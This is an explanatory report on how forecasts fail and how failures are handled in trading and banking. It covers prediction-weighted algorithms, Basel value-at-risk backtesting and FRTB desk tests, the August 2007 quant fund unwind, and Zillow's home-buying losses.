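The answer is the same as in the battery example when a trader doubts whether a signal works at all. If the forecast return is right with probability p and the true return is otherwise zero, the best position is p times the Kelly position. With p = 0.5, a full Kelly position has zero growth on average, while half that position averages 25% of the growth that the full position would earn if the signal were certain to work.

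Learning the weight from results is much harder in trading than on a grid. The formula for the battery's λ also works for returns, but returns are mostly noise. If a signal explains 1% of the variation in returns, the low end of what traders consider meaningful, the standard error of the estimated λ after n independent forecasts is about 10/√n. Reducing it to 0.25 takes about 1,600 forecasts, or more than six years of daily trading in one asset. Trading many assets or forecasting more often helps, but a daily trader who waits for clear evidence before reducing λ may wait far too long. A permanently smaller position is probably safer, especially because selling in a hurry can be costly when other funds are selling too.

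### Are worst-case guarantees too cautious?

Critics of these methods object that a rule designed for the worst possible forecast sacrifices too much performance on ordinary days, and that some rules are brittle, with a tiny forecast error doing almost as much harm as a huge one. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) accept both criticisms in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* and try to fix the rules.

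One of their problems is to sell an asset once before a deadline, knowing only that its price will stay between, say, 10 and 40. The seller accepts the first price that reaches a threshold or, if none does, the final price, which may be as low as 10. Without a forecast, the best threshold is √(10 × 40) = 20, which guarantees at least half of the highest price. A seller who completely trusts a forecast that the highest price will be 18 sets the threshold at 18 and gets the highest price if the forecast is right. But if the price peaks at 17.90, the seller may get only 10.

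The usual definitions of consistency and robustness take the worst case over all forecasts, but the risk of trusting a forecast depends on what it predicts. With a trust weight of 0.5, the new rule can fall short of the best price by a factor of 2.67 for the most dangerous forecasts. For a forecast of 18, the factor is at most 2.22, so the rule follows the forecast completely. For a forecast of 36, the rule moves its threshold only part of the way, from 20 to 25.3. Li, Christianson and Li prove that, for each forecast, no other threshold can improve consistency or robustness without worsening the other.

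A second version reduces brittleness by allowing for a small error in the forecast. With a tolerance of 1, the seller in the example sets the threshold at 17, so a peak of 17.90 no longer leads to a sale at 10.

The researchers tested both versions on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, from 2020 to 2024. Each month the seller had one unit to sell, with the previous month's highest price as the forecast. The error-tolerant version earned 87.2% of what perfect foresight would have earned and the other version 85.7%, compared with 82.4% to 84.4% for the alternatives. This is weak evidence of a trading profit, because the rules used the lowest and highest prices from all five years as their limits, which no trader could have known in 2020, and because investors can't buy the VIX itself, only contracts based on it.

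A second way to answer the criticism of excessive caution is to give the algorithm a confidence signal with each forecast. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) studies whether to rent or buy when nobody knows how long the need will last. Suppose a company can rent a generator for 1 a day or buy it for 100. If it rents for 100 days and then buys, it never pays more than twice what it would have paid if it had known in advance how long it would need the generator.

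Their rule also uses the forecast probability v that the need will last more than 100 days, and α, the largest gap between any stated probability and the true frequency. The company waits the full 100 days unless v is above (4 + 3α)/5. Above that level, it rents for

100 × √((1 − v + α) / (v + α)) days

| Stated probability of a long need | Days before buying, α = 0 | Days before buying, α = 0.1 |
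|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 33 | 45 |
| 99% | 10 | 32 |

If calibration is perfect, the cost averages at most 1.8 times the cost with perfect foresight. As the calibration error α grows, the rule waits longer, and at α = 1/3 it does not use the forecast at all. The rule therefore relies less on a poorly calibrated forecast without anyone having to choose a trust weight.

A probability can also be more useful here than an interval. If there is an 85% chance that the need will be long and a 15% chance that it will be short, a 90% interval has to include both and doesn't help the company decide. With a calibrated probability of 85%, the company would buy after 42 days. Shen and colleagues tested their rule on New York bike rentals, where riders choose between paying by the minute and buying a day pass, and found that it was often the cheapest, though not at every price.

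This answers the complaint about caution well, but it doesn't solve forecast failure, because the company has to know α. A distribution shift can raise α from 0.02 to 0.3 while the rule continues to use 0.02. The tests for false probability claims described earlier can detect the change, but only after enough outcomes have arrived.

### Use in real systems

Blending is common practice on the grid, and PJM was already doing it in 2022. There is much less evidence for weights that adapt automatically. Obst et al. and Wang et al. ran their tests on past French demand, the VIX test also used past data, and both papers on trust-weight control rely on simulations. None of these studies reports a live trial on a grid or with a trader's money.

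The French methods are probably the closest to practical use, because EDF researchers helped develop them and the methods need only the forecasts and outcomes that an operator already has. It is unclear whether EDF now uses them in daily forecasting. AEMO's rule for self-forecasts runs in a live grid, but it allows only weights of 0 and 1.

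## How do bank supervisors penalise a failing risk model?

Large banks forecast every day how much their trading positions could lose by the next day. The usual forecast is *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that the positions should exceed on only 1% of days. A bank with a VaR of €10 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Supervisors let some banks use VaR models to calculate how much capital they need, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. A bank could hold less capital by underestimating its risk, so supervisors count the days on which its loss exceeded the forecast. If there are too many, the bank has to hold more capital. This penalty rises in steps, unlike AEMO's all-or-nothing rule for self-forecasts.

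### From a daily forecast to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standard, and each country puts its own version into law. The capital chapter of the Committee's *Internal models approach* bases modelled capital on *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For a normal distribution, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. If the tails are heavy, expected shortfall is higher than VaR because it depends on how large the worst losses are. Banks calculate it over a horizon of at least ten days and for a period of severe market stress.

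The capital requirement is roughly the larger of the latest expected shortfall and its average over the previous 60 days times a multiplier of at least 1.5. If the latest figure is €100 million and the average is €80 million, a bank with the minimum multiplier needs 1.5 × 80 = €120 million.

Supervisors set the multiplier by testing a different forecast, the one-day VaR. In its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the Basel Committee explains that traders change their positions too much over longer periods for a fair comparison. VaR is also easy to score, since supervisors only need to check whether each day's loss exceeded it. But a loss just above the forecast counts the same as one ten times larger.

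### Counting the exceptions

A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an *exception*. The chapter on testing in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to count exceptions in two ways and use the higher count. One count uses actual profits and losses, and the other uses what the previous day's closing positions would have gained or lost if left unchanged. Only the actual count includes trades made during the day, which can cause a loss the model was not meant to forecast or offset one it should have covered.

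A day counts as an exception if the profit figure or the forecast is missing. This prevents the kind of gap found in AEMO's weekly test.

The number of exceptions over the latest 250 trading days determines the multiplier. The last column shows how much larger a normal-distribution forecast would have to be to bring that exception rate back to 1%.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Increase in capital | Increase needed for normal losses |
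|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | none | none |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 13% | 13% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 17% | 18% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 22% | 22% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 25% | 26% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 28% | 29% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% | 33% |

The last two columns are nearly identical because the Committee chose multipliers to restore 99% coverage. The Committee also says concern about heavy tails was an important factor in choosing the steps, but the steps are no larger than a normal distribution requires. For the heavy-tailed distribution from the reserve example, five exceptions would require a 30% increase, or a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 1.70.

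The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent against badly understating risk. Suppose a bank's model estimates expected shortfall at half its true value. Even in the red zone, the bank must hold only 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 times the true expected shortfall, a third less than the 1.5 times required of a green-zone bank with an accurate model. The supervisor's power to ban the model is a stronger deterrent. The standard allows a ban in the red zone, and in the amber zone if the problems are severe.

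Each exception stays in the count for 250 trading days, so supervisors can still penalise a bank for a fault months after it has corrected the model.

### How often the zones are wrong

Over a single year, chance can make a model look better or worse than it is. The probabilities below come from the Committee's tables, which treat the 250 days as independent.

| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
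|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | below 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

About one correct model in nine gets a penalty, while a model with twice the promised exception rate goes unpenalised 44% of the time. If supervisors rejected models only at seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject just 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. The Committee chose an amber zone because no single threshold keeps both kinds of mistake rare.

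The test's weakness at a 2% exception rate is less serious than it looks because, if losses are normal, that rate means the true standard deviation is only 13% above the model's. If the true standard deviation is double the model's, about 12% of days are exceptions, and the fifth arrives after about 41 trading days on average, which is still two months. A continuous betting test designed for such a change would probably take about half as long.

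### Exceptions that come together

Four exceptions in a year leave a bank in the green zone, even if all four happen in one week. If the model is correct and days are independent, the chance of at least four exceptions in a given five-day week is about one in 20 million. When exceptions cluster like this, the bank has to absorb the losses one after another, with little time to raise capital or reduce its positions.

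Clusters of exceptions usually mean that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. Suppose four years in five are calm, with an exception rate of 0.5%, and the fifth is turbulent, with a rate of 3%. The long-run rate is exactly 1%, as it should be. But the bank would leave the green zone in 87% of turbulent years and only about 1% of calm ones, so almost all the penalties would fall in turbulent years.

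*Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) introduced the best-known test for clustering. The test compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. If exceptions are independent, the two rates should be the same.

Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, in two separate pairs of consecutive days. An exception followed 2 of the 4 exceptions, a rate of 50%, but only 2 of the 245 ordinary days, a rate of 0.8%. The test measures how much better two separate rates explain the record than a single rate does:

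LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with two rates − log-likelihood with one rate)

LR is 12.2, far above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. That threshold is only approximate with so few exceptions, but a direct count gives a similar result. If four exceptions fell on random days, at least two would immediately follow another only about once in 1,700 years. With four exceptions, the bank would still be in the green zone.

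Christoffersen's test only compares consecutive days, so it would miss exceptions on alternate days. Other tests use the gaps between exceptions. At an exception rate of 1%, the average gap should be 100 days, and many very short gaps mixed with a few very long ones suggest clustering. The Basel standard lets banks run additional tests like these, but only the number of exceptions sets the multiplier.

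### Tests for each trading desk

A bank-wide test can hide a bad model if one group of traders' losses offset another's gains. The newer Basel rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), therefore also require a test of each *desk*, a group of traders with a common strategy. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in 12 months.

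These limits are lenient. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and about 6 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose true exception rate at the 99% level is 5%, instead of the 1% its model implies, would stay within the first limit 52% of the time. The second limit adds little, since such a desk would average about 21 exceptions at the 97.5% level if its losses were normally distributed. The leniency is probably deliberate, because under the bank-wide limit of five exceptions, about five out of 50 desks with correct models would fail each year by chance.

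Desks also face a *profit and loss attribution test*, which can reveal faults before any large loss. It compares each day's profit as calculated by the risk model with the hypothetical profit on the same positions from the more detailed system that the traders use. A large difference suggests that the risk model values the positions too crudely or leaves out something that moves prices.

The test uses two measures over 250 days. *Spearman correlation* ranks the days by profit under each calculation and measures how well the rankings agree. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two distributions of profit. If the risk model shows losses above €1 million on 40 days and the traders' system shows them on 65, the gap at that point is 25/250 = 0.10.

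| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | Desk keeps its model |
| Amber | all other results | all other results | Desk keeps its model, but the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | above 0.12 | Desk must use the standard formula |

A desk is in the green zone only if both results are green, and in the red zone if either is red.

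The amber surcharge cancels part of the capital saving a bank gets from using models. Suppose its approved desks would need €100 million of capital under the standard formula but only €60 million under their models, and the amber desks account for a fifth of the €100 million. The surcharge rate is half of that fifth, or 10%. Applied to the €40 million saving, it adds €4 million to the capital the bank needs.

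The correlation test can penalise careful hedging. Suppose the risk model's daily error has a standard deviation of €0.3 million. On an unhedged desk whose daily profit has a standard deviation of €1 million, the correlation is about 0.95, well within the green zone for that measure. If hedging reduces the profit's standard deviation to €0.3 million, the correlation falls to about 0.69, which is red, even though the desk is less risky and the model's error in euros is unchanged.

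A desk that fails either kind of test moves to the *standardised approach*, a formula in which supervisors set the risk weights and correlations. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memo on the American version, the formula is deliberately conservative and will probably require more capital. To use its model again, the desk needs a green attribution result and 12 months within the exception limits. If desks that pass account for less than 10% of the bank's market-risk capital, the bank can no longer use models at all.

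### Where the rules apply in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the desk-level rules aren't yet binding in the EU, the UK or the US. Banks there that use models still face the older bank-wide test, which has the same zones but multiplies VaR by 3 to 4. Exceptions raise the multiplier by almost the same percentages as in the newer standard.

| | Start of the new model rules | Effect of the attribution test |
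|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027 | Monitoring only until the end of 2029 |
| UK | 1 January 2028 | Monitoring only for one year, with a proposal for three |
| US | No date yet | Proposal for no automatic effect for three years |

The EU's delay is part of a relief package in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Commission found that desks had trouble passing the attribution test even when their models may not have been at fault. The European Parliament and the Council had three months from June to object, which could be extended by three more, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. More changes may follow, as Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that a workshop in October discussed changing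 the test.

British banks can keep their existing model permissions during 2027 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). In its consultation paper *CP9/26* (2026), the PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, proposes a longer monitoring period because banks doubt that the test can tell good models from poor ones in some situations. The PRA still regards the test as an important safeguard and can act against a trading desk if the results are worrying.

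In March 2026, US agencies proposed moving a desk to the standard formula as soon as the quarterly review showed that the desk had failed the exception test. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes that formula as a "credible fallback approach". On 1 December, the Fed's head of supervision told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*).

Few banks may end up taking these tests. The PRA calls the number of firms planning to use models "surprisingly small". Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's relief had done little to change banks' minds by October. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standard formula. Strict tests can't improve a bank's risk forecasts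 for capital purposes if the bank decides not to use a model.

### March 2020

The exception count works badly when large losses cluster, as they did at the start of the pandemic. A simple model that put the daily standard deviation of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at 1% would have a 99% VaR equal to a fall of 2.3%. The index fell by more than that on 13 days between 24 February and 27 March 2020, including a 12% fall on 16 March. Four earlier falls of more than 2.3%, in May and August 2019, were still within the 250-day count, so an investor who held the index and kept that forecast would have entered the amber zone on 24 February and the red zone on 9 March.

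Real banks hold a mix of positions and update their forecasts, so their exception counts varied. But many models relied on data from the calm months before, and several large banks had a run of exceptions within weeks.

Supervisors quickly softened the penalty. On 30 March the PRA allowed banks to offset the higher multiplier by holding less capital for risks missing from their VaR models. On 16 April the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets at its discretion, to compensate for the part that rises with exceptions. In June EU lawmakers changed the rules so that supervisors could exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 if faults in the model had not caused them.

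That condition is hard to apply. A model trained on quiet markets may have worked as designed and still reacted too slowly in March. If a supervisor calls that bad luck, the bank doesn't have to correct the model before the next crisis, even though its forecasts failed.

### Do the penalties make a crisis worse?

Critics object that exceptions accumulate when markets are falling, so banks face the extra capital requirement when capital is hardest to raise. Moving from the green to the red zone raises a bank's modelled capital requirement by a third. A bank with no capital to spare would have to cut its positions by about a quarter to return to its old requirement. If several banks did this at once, their sales could push prices down further and cause more exceptions.

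The European Central Bank evidently took this risk seriously, since it gave its relief partly so that banks could keep buying and selling for their clients. But the episode can't show how much selling the full penalty would have caused, because supervisors stepped in within weeks, while central banks were buying bonds on a huge scale.

The Basel Committee defends the penalty as a "built-in positive incentive to maintain the predictive quality of the model". The newer rules also limit the sudden increase in required capital. Expected shortfall is already calibrated to stressed markets, so it should rise less than an ordinary VaR when a crisis begins, and the 60-day average spreads out the rise. In "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", supervisors can let desks that fail the tests keep their models, but can require them to update those models for the new conditions as quickly as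 practicable. This is better than deleting the exceptions, because the bank still has to deal with the forecast failure.

Banks may also avoid exceptions by forecasting too much risk. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied Canadian banks and found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days. Accurate 99% forecasts would have produced about 74.

The capital penalty is probably not the main reason banks overstate their risk. Under the probabilities above, exceptions add only about 1.7% on average to the modelled capital of a bank with a correct model, so inflating every forecast by 10% would add far more capital than it saved. Pérignon and colleagues point to extreme caution and to banks underestimating how far losses in one business offset gains in another. Exceptions can also embarrass a bank, which this calculation doesn't include.

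Banks that are short of capital have the opposite incentive, to understate their risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that a fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, especially when the financial system was under strain. This suggests that some banks understate their risk just when an accurate forecast matters most, and a count of exceptions over the past 250 days may reveal this only after the losses have occurred.

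## How did forecast failures in trading turn into large losses?

In the first half of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven funds lost between 5% and 30%, and many deepened the losses by selling at the same time. Zillow, an American property website, lost about $880 million in 2021 on a business that bought homes using price forecasts, according to The Real Deal (2022). Unlike the funds, which saw their results every day, Zillow had to wait months for each home to sell, and it kept buying in the meantime.

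### Three bad days in August 2007

Quantitative funds choose shares with computer models. Many rank thousands of shares by expected return, then buy those near the top and *short* those near the bottom. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. A fund that buys and shorts equal amounts should make money if the top of its ranking does better than the bottom, whether the market rises or falls.

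On Tuesday 7 August 2007, these funds began to lose heavily, although share markets rose that day and the next. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A normal distribution would practically never produce even one such move, so the risk forecasts had failed.

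Funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind on about 3,600 American shares. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners:

position in a share = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − average return yesterday)

The strategy buys shares that did worse than average and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the difference. If the average share rose 1%, it buys a share that fell 1% and shorts half as much of one that rose 2%. The implied forecast is that prices will bounce back. This usually works because the strategy buys what other people are in a hurry to sell. It loses money when a large holder keeps selling for days, so its losses are a good way to detect such sales.

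| Day | Simulated return, 2:1 leverage | Simulated return, 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage here is the total value of a fund's bought and shorted positions divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million bought, $100 million shorted and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1. With the same positions and only $25 million of capital, its leverage is 8:1, and every gain or loss is four times as large relative to capital.

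Even at 2:1 leverage, the three-day loss of 6.85% was extreme. The strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%, which gives 0.90% over three independent days (0.52 × √3). The loss was 7.6 times that. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss at least this large is about one in 70 trillion.

Khandani and Lo had no records of the funds' borrowing, so they inferred it from the fall in the strategy's returns. Competition had cut the average return from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs. A fund needed leverage of nearly 8:1 to keep earning the 1998 return. Low volatility in the years before 2007 made that much leverage look safe.

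### How the selling spread

Khandani and Lo's explanation, the *unwind hypothesis*, starts outside the share market:

1. A large fund or bank trading desk, probably hurt by July's losses on mortgage investments, closes a share portfolio because shares are easy to sell.
2. It sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it shorted. Other funds with similar rankings lose on both, since the first group falls and the second rises.
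3. After two days of losses, these funds reach their own risk limits or their lenders' limits. They cut their positions before Thursday's opening, which moves the same prices further.
4. By Thursday's close the selling has mostly run its course, and on Friday prices move most of the way back.

Borrowing makes the third step almost automatic. A fund at 8:1 that loses 10% of its capital has to cut its positions by about 10% to return to 8:1. Suppose that when all the similar funds cut by 1%, prices move 0.15% against them. A first price loss of 1% then costs each fund 4% of its capital, so they all cut by 4%, and this moves prices by another 0.6%. The next round adds 0.36%, and so on:

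total loss = first loss / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 × first loss

| Leverage | Extra loss in the next round, per 1% | Total loss after a first loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.30% | 1.4% |
| 8:1 | 0.60% | 2.5% |
| 12:1 | 0.90% | 10% |

Above leverage of about 13:1, the rounds of selling stop shrinking and continue until outside buyers step in. The 0.15% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Halving the combined size of the similar funds has the same effect as halving their leverage, because each 1% cut then puts half as many shares on the market.

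### How good is the evidence?

The timing fits the hypothesis well. Quantitative funds lost heavily on two days when the overall market was rising, which rules out an ordinary crash. The simulated losses were worst among medium-sized companies, at 8% to 9% over the three days for several size groups. The funds probably traded these shares most, since the largest companies offered them little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound is the strongest evidence, because there would have been no reason for prices to reverse if the ranking methods had stopped working for good.

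In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, the same simulated strategy showed no unusual losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 there was much more money in such strategies, more borrowing, and more firms that held both shares and credit investments.

But the evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no trading records from funds or their brokers. They call their hypothesis tentative and can't say whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to reduce risk.

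Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), simulates portfolios based on five valuation measures and finds that the unwinding began in July. The published version says the unwinding lasted until the end of the year. It dates one burst of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and another to the morning of 6 August, a day before the losses in the table. It also finds signs that traders who normally buy from hurried sellers withdrew from 8 August, leaving fewer buyers just as more funds wanted to sell. *WARNING* (2010), which Lo co-wrote, still calls the hypothesis plausible but not purely quantitative. The hypothesis is probably right in outline, though all three papers share an author and none identifies the first seller.

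### Would it have been better to hold on?

The next table applies different responses to the simulated returns, starting with 100 of capital and 8:1 leverage at Monday's close. It leaves out trading costs. In the last three rows, the fund trades every evening to restore 8:1 leverage until it responds.

| Response | Capital on Thursday evening | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positions the same size | 72.6 | 96.3 |
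| Trade back to 8:1 every evening | 74.9 | 92.6 |
| Cut to 4:1 on Wednesday evening | 79.7 | 89.2 |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Close everything on Thursday evening | 74.9 | 74.9 |

A fund that kept its positions would have lost 3.7% over the four days, while one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost 25%.

The failure was easy to detect. A CUSUM on the strategy's losses, with the settings used earlier (k = 0.5 and h = 5), would have reached about 2.0 on Tuesday and 7.2 on Wednesday, triggering the alarm after two bad days. A fund that then closed all its positions would have lost 15%. An electricity operator can stop using a wind forecast without affecting the wind, but when many funds stop using similar share forecasts on the same day, they add to the losses they are trying to escape.

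Holding on was risky and is not always the right choice. Nobody knew on Wednesday evening that prices would recover on Friday, and by Thursday evening the fund that kept its positions had leverage of 11:1. Seven more days like that Thursday would have wiped it out, though its lenders would probably have stepped in much sooner.

### Zillow's slow failure

In 2018, Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a program that bought homes for cash, renovated them and tried to resell them at a profit. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead.

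Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). It lost about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it later expected to sell them for. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter, according to the investors' complaint as summarised by their lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026).

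Zillow paid $350,000 for one home and almost immediately listed it for $366,000, but sold it three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before holding and closing costs (Fortune, 2022). During those three months, Zillow was using the same forecasting system to set offers for thousands of other homes.

Fast growth makes this delay much more expensive. Suppose a company's forecasts fail on 1 January and each home takes six months to resell. If the company buys 1,000 homes a quarter, by the end of September it has bought 3,000 on failed forecasts and knows the result for 1,000 of them. If it instead doubles its purchases each quarter after the first, it has bought 7,000 and still knows the result for only 1,000. Zillow was closer to the second case. In its last full quarter of buying, its stock of unsold homes grew by 6,648, and many of the homes it sold were probably bought before the surge.

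Homeowners also choose which offers to accept, so even an unbiased forecast can lead a company to overpay. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the homes it buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average. A test of the model on all homes would therefore show less overpricing on average than the company's actual purchases.

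### Bad forecasts or high offers?

Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated. Investors who sued Zillow give a different explanation, which the judge summarises in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). They allege that Zillow was falling behind its competitors by early 2021 and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. They say managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% and purchases more than doubled in one quarter, while Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

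The size of the losses is consistent with the investors' account. According to the order, the write-down could reach $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $31,600 each. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, so the write-down would be about 8% of the price. Adding 7% to every offer would explain most of that, but 7% was the alleged maximum. If the average increase was 3.5%, it would explain less than half of the write-down.

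Some evidence also supports Barton's explanation. The Real Deal reports that Zillow later sold its remaining homes faster and at much smaller losses than it had expected. The write-down, which was also a forecast, was therefore too pessimistic. This suggests that Zillow did find prices hard to predict, in both directions.

Both explanations may be partly right. To tell them apart, the company would need to record the model's forecast, the offer and the resale price for every home. The gap between the forecast and the resale price measures the model's error, while the gap between the forecast and the offer shows what managers added. If the company tracked only the model's accuracy, it could see good results while overpaying for every home.

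The alleged programme may also have delayed sales. The investors say Zillow cut its contractors' pay and the scope of their work, so many contractors turned jobs down and unsold homes piled up. Zillow admitted a backlog but blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Whatever the cause, a longer wait makes the original price forecast less reliable. If price changes are independent from month to month, the typical forecast error is about 1.4 times as large for a home that sells after six months as for one that sells after three.

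No court has decided which explanation is right. The district court let investors sue as a group in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld this in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025)). The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe (2026), in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). On 28 October, Zillow said it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle (Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The deal still needs court approval. The lawsuit was about what Zillow told its shareholders, so even a trial might not have established why the company overpaid.

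### Safeguards for a fast failure

A fund can't see its competitors' positions, but it can plan for them all selling at once. The simulated loss over the three days of August 2007 was 6.85% at 2:1 leverage. If a fund is willing to lose 15% of its capital in a repeat of those days, its highest acceptable leverage is 2 × 15 / 6.85, or about 4.4:1. In normal times, it would make 45% less profit at that leverage than at 8:1.

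Voluntary limits tend not to last because of that cost. Khandani and Lo point out that if every fund agreed to borrow less, each would gain by secretly borrowing more. A limit is more likely to work if lenders or regulators impose it. Lenders can see several funds' positions, so they could set a lower limit for funds that hold the same shares.

Lower leverage also gives a fund time to sell gradually. In the Bitcoin simulation by Kvasiuk and colleagues, doubling a trade multiplies its cost by about 2.8, so selling in four equal parts costs half as much as selling all at once, provided that prices recover between sales. If other funds are selling too, prices may not recover, and a fund that waits gets a worse price. Each fund is therefore tempted to sell first, even though gradual selling is better for the group. In the simulation, a fund that closed all its positions on Tuesday evening would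 have lost only 4.6%, less than any other fund that sold out.

### Safeguards for a slow failure

A home-buying company needs a limit on how many homes it owns whose forecasts it hasn't yet been able to check:

most unsold homes = loss the company can afford / (average price × possible forecast error)

If the company can afford to lose $100 million, homes cost $400,000 and the forecast could be 8% too high, the limit is 3,125 homes. Zillow's inventory grew by more than twice that number in one quarter. The formula must use the error after a forecast failure, because a company that used an ordinary error of 2% would set its limit at 12,500 homes.

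A second limit could tie purchases to completed sales. If Zillow had bought no more than 1.5 homes for each one it sold, it would have bought at most 4,548 in the third quarter instead of 9,680. At the average write-down of $31,600, that would have reduced losses by about $160 million. But such a rule also slows a company whose forecasts are good, and a competitor without the rule could overtake it.

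Asking prices can give an earlier warning than sales. On 31 October 2021, two days before the closure, analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid. A company could compare its own asking prices with its purchase prices every day. A rise in the number of homes with no offers after two weeks would be another early sign, though it might only mean that the asking prices were too high.

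### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, but much more slowly. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that these funds lost 4.2% between June and late July, while American shares rose about 8%. Funds run by human stock-pickers did not have similar losses.

MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, found that the shares funds had shorted most heavily did unusually well, while profitable companies and recent winners, which such funds tend to buy, did badly. The effects also reinforced one another. For example, heavily shorted shares that were also volatile rose by more than a standard model would predict from the two features separately. Shares with similar characteristics also moved together less than before, which MSCI interprets as a sign that funds were closing crowded positions. MSCI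 had no data on what the funds held, and it has a commercial interest in selling measures of crowding, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

This loss would have been far harder for an error monitor to detect than the one in 2007. It averaged about 0.11% a day over 38 trading days, a shift of only about 0.2 standard deviations for a single fund with a daily standard deviation of 0.5%. With h = 5, CUSUM takes 38 forecasts on average to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed this smaller one. A loss of at least 4.2% over 38 days would also happen by chance about one time in 12. The clearer warning was that many similar funds were losing money at the same time.

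Funds partly recovered in this case too. They regained about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month and ended it down roughly 2% (Hedgeweek (2025)). Losses returned in October, when Hedgeweek reported that quantitative funds were down 1.7% month to date as crowded trades reversed. One large Renaissance Technologies fund had reportedly lost about 15% by 10 October.

Crowded trades hurt systematic funds again in 2026. Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that the funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, as many were caught in such trades. Institutional Investor reports that a group of widely held shares fell 10.6% as crowded trades reversed in July. PivotalPath, a firm that tracks hedge funds, said the fall in one index closely matched the 9% loss its models had projected for a selloff.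 If so, investors can estimate some of the losses from shared exposure in advance, even if they can't predict when they will happen.

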